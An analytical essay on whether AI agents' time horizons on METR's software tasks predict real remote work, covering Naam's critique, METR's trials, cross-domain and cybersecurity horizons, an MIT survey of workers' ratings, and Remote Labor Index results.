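Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argued in November 2026 that the influential charts of time horizons are wrong about real work, and that the error is growing. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Google DeepMind published its figures with Gemini 4 Argon, in a chart much like OpenAI's. Google's chart covers only one period, so it provides no evidence about growth.

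Naam estimates benchmark horizons from ECI scores, using his rule that the horizon doubles with every five points. His estimates are 33 times OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times Google's, which implies benchmark horizons of about nine hours and six hours, respectively. He also calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overstates real horizons more than 100-fold.

METR hasn't measured those benchmark horizons directly, but this is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Nine hours is only a little more than double the four hours METR found for Claude Mythos Preview, so even a large error in the five-point rule would change the ratio by a factor of about two.

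A fixed gap would only delay the forecast. Naam acknowledges that a 100-fold difference is only about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, a 33-fold gap delays every date by 20 months and a 41-fold gap by 21. The 80% horizon would reach one working month in the second half of 2029 instead of at the end of 2027.

Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening. He compares OpenAI's 80% horizon in June and October and finds that it grew far more slowly than either the METR trend or AI 2027 predicted. If this continues, the benchmark trend will be of little use for predicting when agents will do long projects at work.

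Whether the gap between test tasks and real work appears to be widening depends on the success rate. In March, Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon on METR's tasks was at least 16 hours, while the separate-slopes fit to OpenAI's data gives 50 minutes, a gap of at least 19-fold. By October, Naam's estimate of nine hours at 80% would correspond to about 35 hours at 50%, if the ratio between the two horizons was still about four. OpenAI's 50% horizon on real work was 2.2 hours, a gap of about 16-fold. The exact ratios mean little because the March comparison sets an Anthropic model against OpenAI's agents, but they show no sign at 50% of the widening that Naam found at 80%.

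Naam's figure for the 80% horizon is more reliable than the 16 minutes in the two-point fit because he worked from OpenAI's monthly charts, which contain more information than two bands in two months. The two figures agree partly by coincidence, because Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for some failures he thought unfair to the agents.

### Three replies to Naam

Critics can answer that Naam compares two different measures of task length. METR's times come from capable people who are new to a project, while a researcher who asks an agent for something usually knows the project well. If OpenAI's estimates assume such a researcher, a task in its 16-minute range might take one of METR's contractors several hours. Naam accepts part of this, noting that METR expected experts to be faster, by as much as ten times on some estimates, and that *AI 2027* also warned of a gap between benchmark and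 real times. But he replies that factors of 33 and 41 are much larger than ten.

A tenfold difference in speed would still leave only three- to fourfold gaps, close to Redwood Research's estimate of a two- to threefold gap for typical internal tasks at AI companies. The only direct measurements of the speed difference come from METR's own repository, where times differed by a factor of 5 to 18. Dividing Naam's 33 by these factors leaves a gap of about two- to sevenfold. The measurements cover only a few issues, but those issues took maintainers 5 to 20 minutes, about as long as OpenAI's 80% horizon, which is the task length that matters for this comparison.

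METR says that different conventions for human times could change a time horizon by more than a factor of 1.25, and that its choices involved judgement. The factor of 1.25 is a minimum, but it is far too small to explain Naam's gap without a large difference in expertise.

This reply supports METR's measurements better than it supports the forecast. If an experienced employee works five times as fast as METR's contractors, a project that takes that employee a month is a five-month task on METR's scale, and agents would reach it about nine months later than the trend suggests. If the employee is 18 times as fast, the delay is about 17 months. The newcomer's time is a fair standard for a remote worker's first assignments, because a human hire would also have to learn the project, but it is too lenient for a worker expected to replace someone with years of experience at the company.

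Another reply is that METR removes from its tests problems that agents sometimes face in real research work, such as ambiguous or impossible requests from researchers and tools that fail. Naam's adjustment to OpenAI's figure is meant to correct for these problems, and he reports that changing the size of the correction hardly affects his overall conclusions.

A human comparison would be more informative than the correction, but nobody has measured how often OpenAI's researchers would complete the same tasks within the estimated time. METR's human testers had a 50% time horizon of only about an hour and a half, so an agent's 80% success rate on 16-minute tasks could be poor or ordinary, depending on how often a competent person would also fail them.

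Ambiguity is nevertheless part of the work, and a remote worker would have to resolve it by asking questions. An agent that guesses what its manager meant and delivers the wrong thing has failed at something a good employee does well. Treating these cases as unfair to the agent is reasonable when measuring coding skill, but an employer who wants to know whether an agent can replace a colleague should count most of them as failures.

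The gap between test tasks and real work could also grow with task length, and none of these replies rules that out. A task that takes a person an hour can often stand alone, but most work that takes several weeks depends on other people, earlier decisions and information that arrives along the way. METR has to leave these out to make a long task that a program can score.

According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-verify tasks in METR's original set, and people disagree about what the difference means. Data from Anthropic would make the disagreement easier to settle, but Naam criticises the company for publishing nothing as detailed as OpenAI's figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) doesn't provide that data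 because Anthropic redacted evidence from it, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

### METR's judgement tasks

OpenAI's classifier and METR's scoring programs both work best when it is clear whether a task succeeded. Judgement tasks need a different test, because only a knowledgeable person can assess the quality of the work. In their November 2026 post, Kinniment and colleagues added some judgement tasks that matter for automating AI research.

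In one task, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers, who do this work themselves, score the design. The designer must decide which ability is worth measuring, find a way to measure it, and anticipate how the result could mislead. No program can score these decisions, and a badly chosen evaluation may look fine until someone has spent weeks building it. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

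The models have still improved. METR rated designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". A design could meet a minimum standard without being one that a researcher would choose to build, so the rating could be consistent with none of the designs being useful.

The other task asks models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. It tests whether a model can recognise good reasoning when there is no answer to look up. An AI researcher needs a similar skill to decide which of several plausible explanations for a result to test.

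These tests bear more directly on open-ended work than METR's horizons do, but they cover only one kind of research, designing evaluations, and the judges shared METR's standards and interests. The results also can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Moving from clearly below a bar to borderline above it in a year is progress, but the ratings have no unit for estimating how many more years a model needs to become as good as a skilled researcher. Matt Putz, one of the post's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

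Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. One reason to expect these shortfalls is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

OpenAI's researchers reported the same weakness to the company, saying that agents lack research taste and produce poor work that needs close review before anyone uses it at scale. TechRadar adds that seemingly complete assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. Such hidden mistakes make an agent more expensive for its employer than you would expect from its success rate, because someone must check every result carefully.

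OpenAI also asked researchers who had the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with every central idea and said the agents helped to implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

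These accounts are the recollections of a few staff, who may find it hard to tell their own ideas from the agent's after a long exchange. The accounts suggest that agents were starting to contribute to judgement in one area by late 2026. One researcher believed he was still better at recognising promising ideas but had no confidence that this would last. OpenAI found in September that very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning, so researchers were rarely asking them to make high-level decisions.

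Agents' weak judgement matters less in some remote jobs than in research. An employee who receives clear assignments from an attentive manager needs less judgement than one who must decide what to work on. Aschenbrenner's worker, which spends weeks planning and completing a project on its own, would need a great deal.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR has also tested whether AI helps developers work faster on their own projects, rather than on tasks written for a test. For each task, it randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI, then compared completion times. Without random assignment, developers would use AI on the tasks that suit it, which would bias the comparison.

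In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their own code when they could use AI, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's research. Yet at that time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete half of METR's one-hour test tasks. Maintainers need less time than newcomers, which explains some of this contrast, and an expert also loses time explaining the issue to the agent.

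The slowdown finding is now out of date. In February 2026, METR reported that its newer data suggested a material speed-up from more recent models. METR also concluded that its trial design had become unreliable.

Some developers declined to take part in METR's follow-up study, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. This removes the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on four of them and make no difference to the others. AI would reduce the total from 20 hours to 16, a speed-up of 1.25 times. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that benefit, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it, and the measured speed-up is only 1.08. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was larger than the raw estimate.

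Developers also now run several agents at once, which makes the time taken on each task a poor measure of productivity. Suppose a developer can do three tasks by hand in two hours each, or start three agents together and finish all three tasks in three hours. Each task takes an hour longer with AI, so a trial that times tasks separately would record a slowdown, even though the developer finished six hours of work in three. This problem would affect most of the working day for OpenAI's researchers, who often run four or more agents.

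Even a perfect trial would measure how much agents help a developer who supervises them, whereas the forecast depends on agents working without supervision. The developer still chooses the task, notices when the agent has misunderstood it and rejects bad work, so the speed-up could become very large before agents can manage alone. A low speed-up is better evidence that agents aren't drop-in remote workers than a high one is that they are, because an agent that could complete whole projects alone would save a competent user a great deal of time.

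METR is changing its trials and exploring other ways to measure the effect, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. Transcripts cover ordinary work and don't require anyone to give up AI, so they avoid the selection problem that spoiled the trials. But as with OpenAI's internal data, someone must estimate how long a person would have taken on tasks that no person did.

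## Time horizons outside software

The last premise of the argument from time horizons is that findings about software also apply to remote work in general. Most remote employees do other work, such as answering customers, checking invoices, planning projects or editing reports, mostly in ordinary office applications. Agents' time horizons on such work could be much shorter than on software, or could grow more slowly. Task length could also predict an AI's success so poorly that a time horizon for the work would be meaningless.

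### METR's study of other benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) uses existing data to examine time horizons in other fields. It covers nine benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people. These include maths contests, science questions, programming puzzles, tasks on a desktop computer or a website, and questions about videos. The paper also uses records of Tesla's self-driving software.

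Many benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the success-duration curve. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks take people 10 minutes, the other half take 80 minutes, and a model scores 60%. With a slope of 0.6, a horizon of 50 minutes fits, because the model would then pass 80% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones. But with a slope of 0.1, the same score would imply a horizon of eight hours.

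When a benchmark reported separate results for easier and harder questions, METR also estimated the slope. It dropped a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models had slopes below 0.25, which means that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. It corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. When METR applied the rough method to its own software tasks, the horizons were usually within 25% of the original ones.

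The human times were even rougher. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the study, timed himself on 28 maths problems and used his own practice for job interviews to estimate how long programming puzzles take. For driving, METR counted an hour without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task.

| Field | 50% horizon in early to mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
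| Using a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to software |
| Tesla's self-driving software | – | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

The time horizons measured in this work are now out of date. METR's best 50% horizon on software was about 100 minutes at the time, and at least 16 hours by March 2026. The comparison between fields is the more lasting result. Software was not an outlier among subjects that depend on written reasoning, and METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

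Of these domains, computer use matters most to the forecast of drop-in remote workers. Aschenbrenner expected it to be the most straightforward of his three missing ingredients, but in 2025 agents had a time horizon of about two minutes on it. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, more than 75% of the sampled failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had planned the right steps. More accurate clicking may not be enough to fix the problem, because agents did about as badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure.

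METR put computer use about two years behind the fields that depend on written reasoning. If the 50-fold gap has stayed the same, the 660-hour software horizon that the four-month trend gives for the end of 2027 would correspond to 13 hours on computer use. An agent could then complete about half of the programming tasks that take a person four months, but in the applications that most employees use, it would reach that success rate only on tasks that take less than two days. Developers may since have closed much of the gap by training agents on computer use. The study had too few fields with short horizons to show whether they tend to catch up or stagnate.

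The driving result shows how much the doubling time can matter. A 50-fold gap closes in less than two years if time horizons double every four months, but in more than nine years if they double every 20 months. The driving data were poor because they came from drivers' own reports and other apps, and drivers may have used the system only where they trusted it. METR also thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo does not publish the necessary figures.

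The similar doubling times outside software are weaker evidence than they appear. Nearly all the benchmarks consist of tasks that are cheap to run and score, and people may tend to build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen. METR notes that its benchmarks mostly leave out the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

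### Work whose length says little about its difficulty

The study found that time horizons do not apply to some kinds of work. On Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this decline gives a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but the model was not close to being able to do 16 hours of human work. To check whether irrelevant footage explained the result, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which marks the relevant part of each video. The length of that part made almost no difference to accuracy.

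METR suspects that the number of steps explains why a video's length doesn't predict how well a model answers questions about it. A question about an hour-long film is usually no longer than one about a short clip, so the model needs about as many steps to answer it. In debugging, by contrast, a longer task usually has more steps that must all go right. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also had no significant relationship with what the client paid. This surprised METR because the jobs seemed similar to its own tasks.

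The time a task takes humans can also stop predicting whether AI models succeed at it as the models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models of 2025 did about as well on questions that take experts a long time as on quicker ones, so METR could not measure their horizons reliably.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the field closest to software, and it has newer measurements. The UK's AISI gives models self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, and compares their success with the time an expert needs. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, focuses on the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. With that limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. GPT-5, released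 a few weeks earlier, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's software tasks.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made a separate estimate with METR's method, using 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the best models of early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

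| Estimate | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, made in November 2025 | 50% and 80% | – | 8 months |
| AISI, made in February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI's calculation for METR's software tasks | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

The recent figures are close to METR's, and the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of faster growth, because its tasks had become too easy. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

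The cyber horizon depends heavily on the token budget. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The larger budget lengthened the horizon as much as ten months of progress would at the doubling time Lyptus estimated. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6's three-hour horizon on these tasks and its 12-hour horizon on METR's software tasks could therefore reflect different token budgets as much as different skill.

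AISI has since turned to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack from beginning to end. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the hardest one, a fictional company's network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released a few months before GPT-6 Astra, failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The 15.4 hours are the agent's running time, not a time horizon.

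The agents had only a goal, and they formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools to reach it. This is closer to open-ended work than the short tasks are, but the conditions were favourable. Help Net Security reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no people were defending the network, and that the goal was narrow: to recover one administrator's password hash. A mistake in the range's router also let the agents reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Cybersecurity results, like software, are easier to check than much office work, because an attacker knows at once whether a recovered hash is correct.

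### Workers' ratings of AI on ordinary work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT FutureTech group, provides the broadest evidence on other occupations. Experienced workers judged AI answers to thousands of tasks drawn from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. This left 11,768 of 18,786 tasks and removed mostly physical work. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task. Each example was at most about 150 words long, contained all the information needed, and asked only for a written answer.

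The analysis covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered each example in up to 700 words. The judges had at least six months' experience in the task's occupation and did not know that an AI had written the answers. They confirmed that the example was realistic, stated how long the task would take a person, and scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would receive it. A score of 7 meant the manager could use the answer without edits, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for problems such as failed attention checks and implausible times.

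Of the 60,845 ratings that remained, 60% were at least 7, almost 50% were at least 8, and 27% were 9. The median task length was 2 hours 45 minutes. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the leading models gave usable answers about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% of the time in the third quarter of 2025. Average success was lowest in legal work, at 50%, and highest on the written parts of installation and repair work, at 69%.

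Success declined very little as tasks became longer. A task ten times as long had log-odds of success only 0.27 lower, which reduces a 60% success rate by less than seven percentage points. This is equivalent to a slope of 0.08 per doubling of task length, the form used for METR's curves. When Mertens and colleagues fitted their equation to METR's data, the slope was 0.33, four times as steep. METR's own average is 0.6.

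The study's title compares the effects of the two kinds of curve on workers to a crashing wave and a rising tide. If the curve is steep, a better model succeeds on a group of longer tasks that its predecessor almost always failed, but improves little on shorter tasks, which the predecessor could already do. Workers who do those longer tasks would see AI go from useless to competent in a short time. If the curve is flat, a better model does somewhat better on tasks of every length, so people can see the change coming. Mertens and colleagues found that models from 2025 beat those of 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount in log-odds on short and long tasks, and that gains were similar across most groups of occupations.

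AISI's Zero Energy network looks like a crashing wave, since one generation of models always failed and the next always succeeded. METR's averages show more gradual progress. With a doubling time of four months and a slope of 0.4 per doubling, the log-odds of success rise by 1.2 a year, so agents would go from 20% to 80% success on a kind of software task in about 2.3 years. In the workers' ratings, the leading models' log-odds rose by 0.41 a year, and the same change would take almost seven years. Neither measure shows a jump from one year to the next.

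### What a flat curve does to a horizon

The 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes, where a is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task and b is the slope. If a better model raises the log-odds on every task by 0.3, it multiplies the horizon by 2^(0.3/b). On a task where the old model succeeded half the time, the new one succeeds 57% of the time. This gain is the same for every row of the table, but it lengthens the horizon more where the slope is smaller.

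| Slope b | Growth in the horizon when log-odds rise by 0.3 | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | Doubling time if log-odds rise by 0.4 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (METR's average in 2025) | 1.4-fold | 5 | 18 months |
| 0.4 (about that of Claude Opus 4.5) | 1.7-fold | 11 | 12 months |
| 0.25 (METR's limit for a meaningful horizon) | 2.3-fold | 47 | 7.5 months |
| 0.1 | 8-fold | 15,000 | 3 months |
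| 0.08 (workers' ratings) | 13-fold | 160,000 | 2.4 months |

The last column shows how a flat curve can make slow progress look fast. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the length of task the leading models they tested could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates for software. But the odds of success on a given task grew about 1.5-fold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for METR's software tasks, assuming a doubling time of four months and a slope of 0.4. The researchers warn that when the curve is nearly flat, even a tiny upward shift gives an extremely short doubling time. They prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself, and find that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

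Applying their fitted equation for the leading models to three dates shows how far the two measures can diverge.

| | Second quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | End of 2027, if the trend holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks | 61% | 73% | 87% |
| Success on one-day tasks | 54% | 67% | 84% |
| Success on one-week tasks | 49% | 62% | 81% |
| 50% horizon | 30 hours | 8 working months | 1,000 working years |
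| 80% horizon | 3 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 65 hours |

The horizons in this table are not credible. The tasks in the survey rarely took more than a week, and a model that writes 700 words hasn't done eight months of work. The success rates are unremarkable and change gradually with task length, but the horizons are calculated by dividing small differences in those rates by a tiny slope, which can give anything from seconds to centuries. This also magnifies errors. If judges had accepted 53% of answers at some length instead of 50%, the horizon would almost triple.

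Nguyen and Fithian call the condition that fails here predictiveness, meaning that the time a task takes people must predict how hard it is for an AI. They suggest comparing two AIs' success rates at each of their horizons. If the AI with the much longer horizon succeeds only slightly more often at either length, the jump in the horizon is misleading. METR's software tasks pass this test overall, except between 2 and 30 minutes. Where a field's tasks fail it, researchers can still give each AI an ability score without converting it into hours. Nguyen and Fithian add that in fields such as robotics, some other property of a task may be a better scale than human time.

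A flat curve means that an AI remote worker would be limited more by its reliability than by the length of its tasks. If the workers' ratings were the right guide, an AI at the end of 2027 would do almost as well on a week's assignment as on an hour's, but its answers to about one in eight one-hour tasks would need further work. It would not reach a 95% success rate on one-hour tasks until about mid-2030. Mertens and colleagues themselves project that AI will produce usable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound because they expect growth in computing power to become harder to sustain.

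### Why the workers' curve is so flat

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations. METR's data include tasks of a few seconds that models almost never fail, which could steepen its curve, but removing the shortest tasks only reduced the slope from 0.33 to 0.30. Combining models of different ability could flatten a curve, but few single-model curves were much steeper.

Wrong estimates of task length would also flatten the curve, because short tasks mislabeled as long raise the success rate of long tasks. Judges would need a median error of 5.5-fold to produce the whole difference. METR's researchers are much more accurate with their own tasks. Barry found that 80% of their estimates fall within a factor of four, which implies a median error of about twofold. Workers who guess in an online survey may be less accurate, so error could explain part of the difference but probably not most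 of it.

The researchers think the kind of work is a more important reason. METR's tasks have a right answer, and one mistake can make the whole result wrong, while many different versions of a memo or a lesson plan can be good enough, even with a weak paragraph. In their model, the slope is steep when longer tasks have more steps that each depend on the previous one.

The results for separate occupations suggest that the form of the test matters as much as the field. When models answered a short description with a short text, tasks in computer and mathematical occupations had a slope of 0.09, almost the same as management's 0.08. But METR finds a steep curve for programming when agents must carry out the steps and build something that runs.

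A 150-word example can describe a project that takes a person a week, but it already supplies the facts that person would have to collect, and the answer may be a plan for the work instead of the work itself. The number of steps needed then hardly changes with the project's stated length. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they excluded tasks that depend on opening files, navigating software or going back and forth with other people. These activities account for most of the difference between a remote worker and a chatbot. They argue that the 700-word limit on answers should have hurt long tasks most and so made the curve steeper, and 84% of the answers were under 600 words. This addresses the concern about short answers but not the one about short examples.

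The survey is good evidence that AI could write acceptable text for a wide range of jobs by 2025. It is weak evidence on whether agents can do a week of connected work in those jobs, so the flat curve doesn't refute METR's steep one. It does show that the time horizon on software tasks can't be assumed to hold for other work.

### Why software may be a special case

Developers improve agents largely by reinforcement learning, which needs a huge number of scored attempts and so works best where a program can do the scoring. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 tasks with 100 attempts at each. If the tasks are programming problems and each test takes one second, scoring all 100,000 attempts takes 28 hours on one computer. If they are legal memos and a lawyer needs 15 minutes to judge each one, scoring takes 25,000 hours, or more than 12 working years. Lawyers may also disagree, and a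 model trained on their scores may learn to write memos that are convincing but wrong. Using another AI as the judge costs less, but the model then learns that judge's mistakes. If this account is right, agents improve fastest at work like software and mathematics, and the recent doubling times for software overstate how fast they are improving at most other jobs.

This account fits fairly well with Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and compared how well each predicted later ones. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's 50% horizon and Epoch's index of mathematics benchmarks, the best description was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models. The reasoning models' line began with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast.

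Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, even though it also consists of programming problems that a computer scores. Unusually, it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. If reasoning models improved less there because developers hadn't trained them for those conditions, then automatic scoring alone is not enough to produce acceleration, and the gains from training transfer poorly even to closely related work. This evidence is thin, however, because WeirdML has a short record.

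The effect of automatic checking on the forecast depends on how much of a job can be checked that way. A program can test whether a bookkeeper's accounts balance or whether a booking system accepted a reservation, but nobody can quickly test whether a manager gave good advice to an unhappy employee. Remote jobs include both kinds of task, and METR points out that the date of automation depends on progress in the last skills that AI learns. An agent that does 90% of a job's tasks very well may still need a person for the rest.

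### The case that agents' skills carry over

The opposing view is that long software tasks teach skills that apply to other work. To finish a day-long programming task, an agent must divide a goal into parts, keep track of what it has tried, notice when something has gone wrong and change its plan. Organising a conference or preparing a budget takes the same skills. Much office work also takes place in files and databases that an agent can operate by writing code, so better programming helps with spreadsheets, data analysis and reports.

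METR's cross-domain results give this view some support. In 2025 the time horizon for computer use was much shorter than for software but growing at a similar rate, whereas it should have fallen further behind if gains were confined to the fields that developers trained hardest. The cyber results also give some support. General-purpose models solved the Zero Energy network, and Help Net Security reports that AISI saw signs of stronger autonomous problem-solving than on its earlier ranges. But programs can check results in both computer use and cybersecurity, so developers could have trained models for them directly.

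The workers' ratings are better evidence for transfer because no program could have scored most of the answers. The leading models' ratings rose from 2024 to 2025 in almost every group of occupations, but only about a third as fast, in log-odds, as performance on METR's software tasks. This suggests that gains spread to work that is hard to check, but more weakly. METR's tests of judgement tasks in AI research fit this pattern, as newer models improved but still fell short of people. The survey is weak evidence about agents because it tested written answers and its latest models were from August 2025.

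Computers can master closely related skills years apart. METR observes that they became superhuman at chess in 1997, at Go only in 2016, and at poker between 2017 and 2019. Each program played one game, whereas a language model learns many kinds of work at once, so the delays between fields should be shorter now. Even a two-year delay would matter for the 2027 forecasts. If agents become able to do month-long software projects reliably at the end of 2027, and other remote work follows two years later, a general remote worker would arrive at the end of 2029.

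Success rates on complete freelance projects in many fields would distinguish between the two views better than any time horizon, because the agent has to deliver finished work. If skills carry over, the share of projects accepted should rise at a similar pace in fields where work is easy to check and fields where it is hard, even if it starts lower where checking is hard. If automatic checking drives progress, the share should rise mainly where a program could judge the result.

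## Direct tests of remote jobs, and signs of replacement

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on complete freelance projects from many fields, and people judge whether a client would accept the work. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. Labour-market data address the separate question of whether employers have started using AI for work they used to hire people to do.

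### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research group, and the data company Scale AI built the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mostly from work that freelancers had already done. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The freelancers had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs. For each project, they supplied the brief, input files, finished work, time taken and price. The researchers added some work they found online and a few pieces they commissioned. They started with 550 projects and kept 240.

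The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The researchers left out physical work, work that requires client contact, and work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded back-end programming, which reviewers can't easily inspect in a web browser. The selection leaves out some work that suits agents well and some that suits them badly.

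The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000. The means work out to about $22 an hour, far below the $150 an hour that METR uses for skilled programmers, so an agent has to be cheap to save a client money.

An agent receives the brief and the input files. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether it fulfils the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but some design work met every item and still fell short of professional standards, so they switched to a single overall judgement.

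Three evaluators judge each submission and the majority decides. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because evaluators who fail almost every submission will usually agree. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of submissions at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

The Center for AI Safety has tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overrated the newest ones. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but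 its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge must open and examine the 3D file, which requires computer skills that agents lack.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

At launch, the best agent, from the start-up Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five, GPT-5 four and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. According to Futurism's *A New Paper Tested AI's Ability to Do Actually Online Freelance Work*, the agents earned $1,810 of a possible $143,991, or 1.3%. The projects they completed were therefore cheaper than average.

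Scale Labs found poor quality, the most common problem, in 45.6% of the failures and incomplete work in 35.7%. Other submissions had corrupt files or were inconsistent, for example showing a house whose design changed between views. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

CAIS published results for three newer models in July 2026. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%. Clark and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%, but both CAIS and Scale Labs now list 15.8%. The late-July leaderboard predates the models released in the autumn.

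Even Fable 5 failed many jobs that it appeared to have done well. When it redesigned an engagement ring around a different stone, its model was much better than those of earlier AIs, but the prongs were crude. CAIS judged that a client would not have accepted the ring design, a floor plan it drew, or an advertisement it animated for a tree-care company.

Five models have both an RLI score and a 50% horizon in a table of METR's results from the Federal Reserve (2026).

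| Model | 50% horizon on METR's tasks | RLI automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.4 hours | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.7 hours | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 4.2% |

Models with longer horizons generally do better on RLI, but a model's horizon is a poor guide to the share of projects it will complete. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is about as long as the median RLI project. If these projects were like METR's software tasks, the model would have completed roughly half of them, but it completed one in 24.

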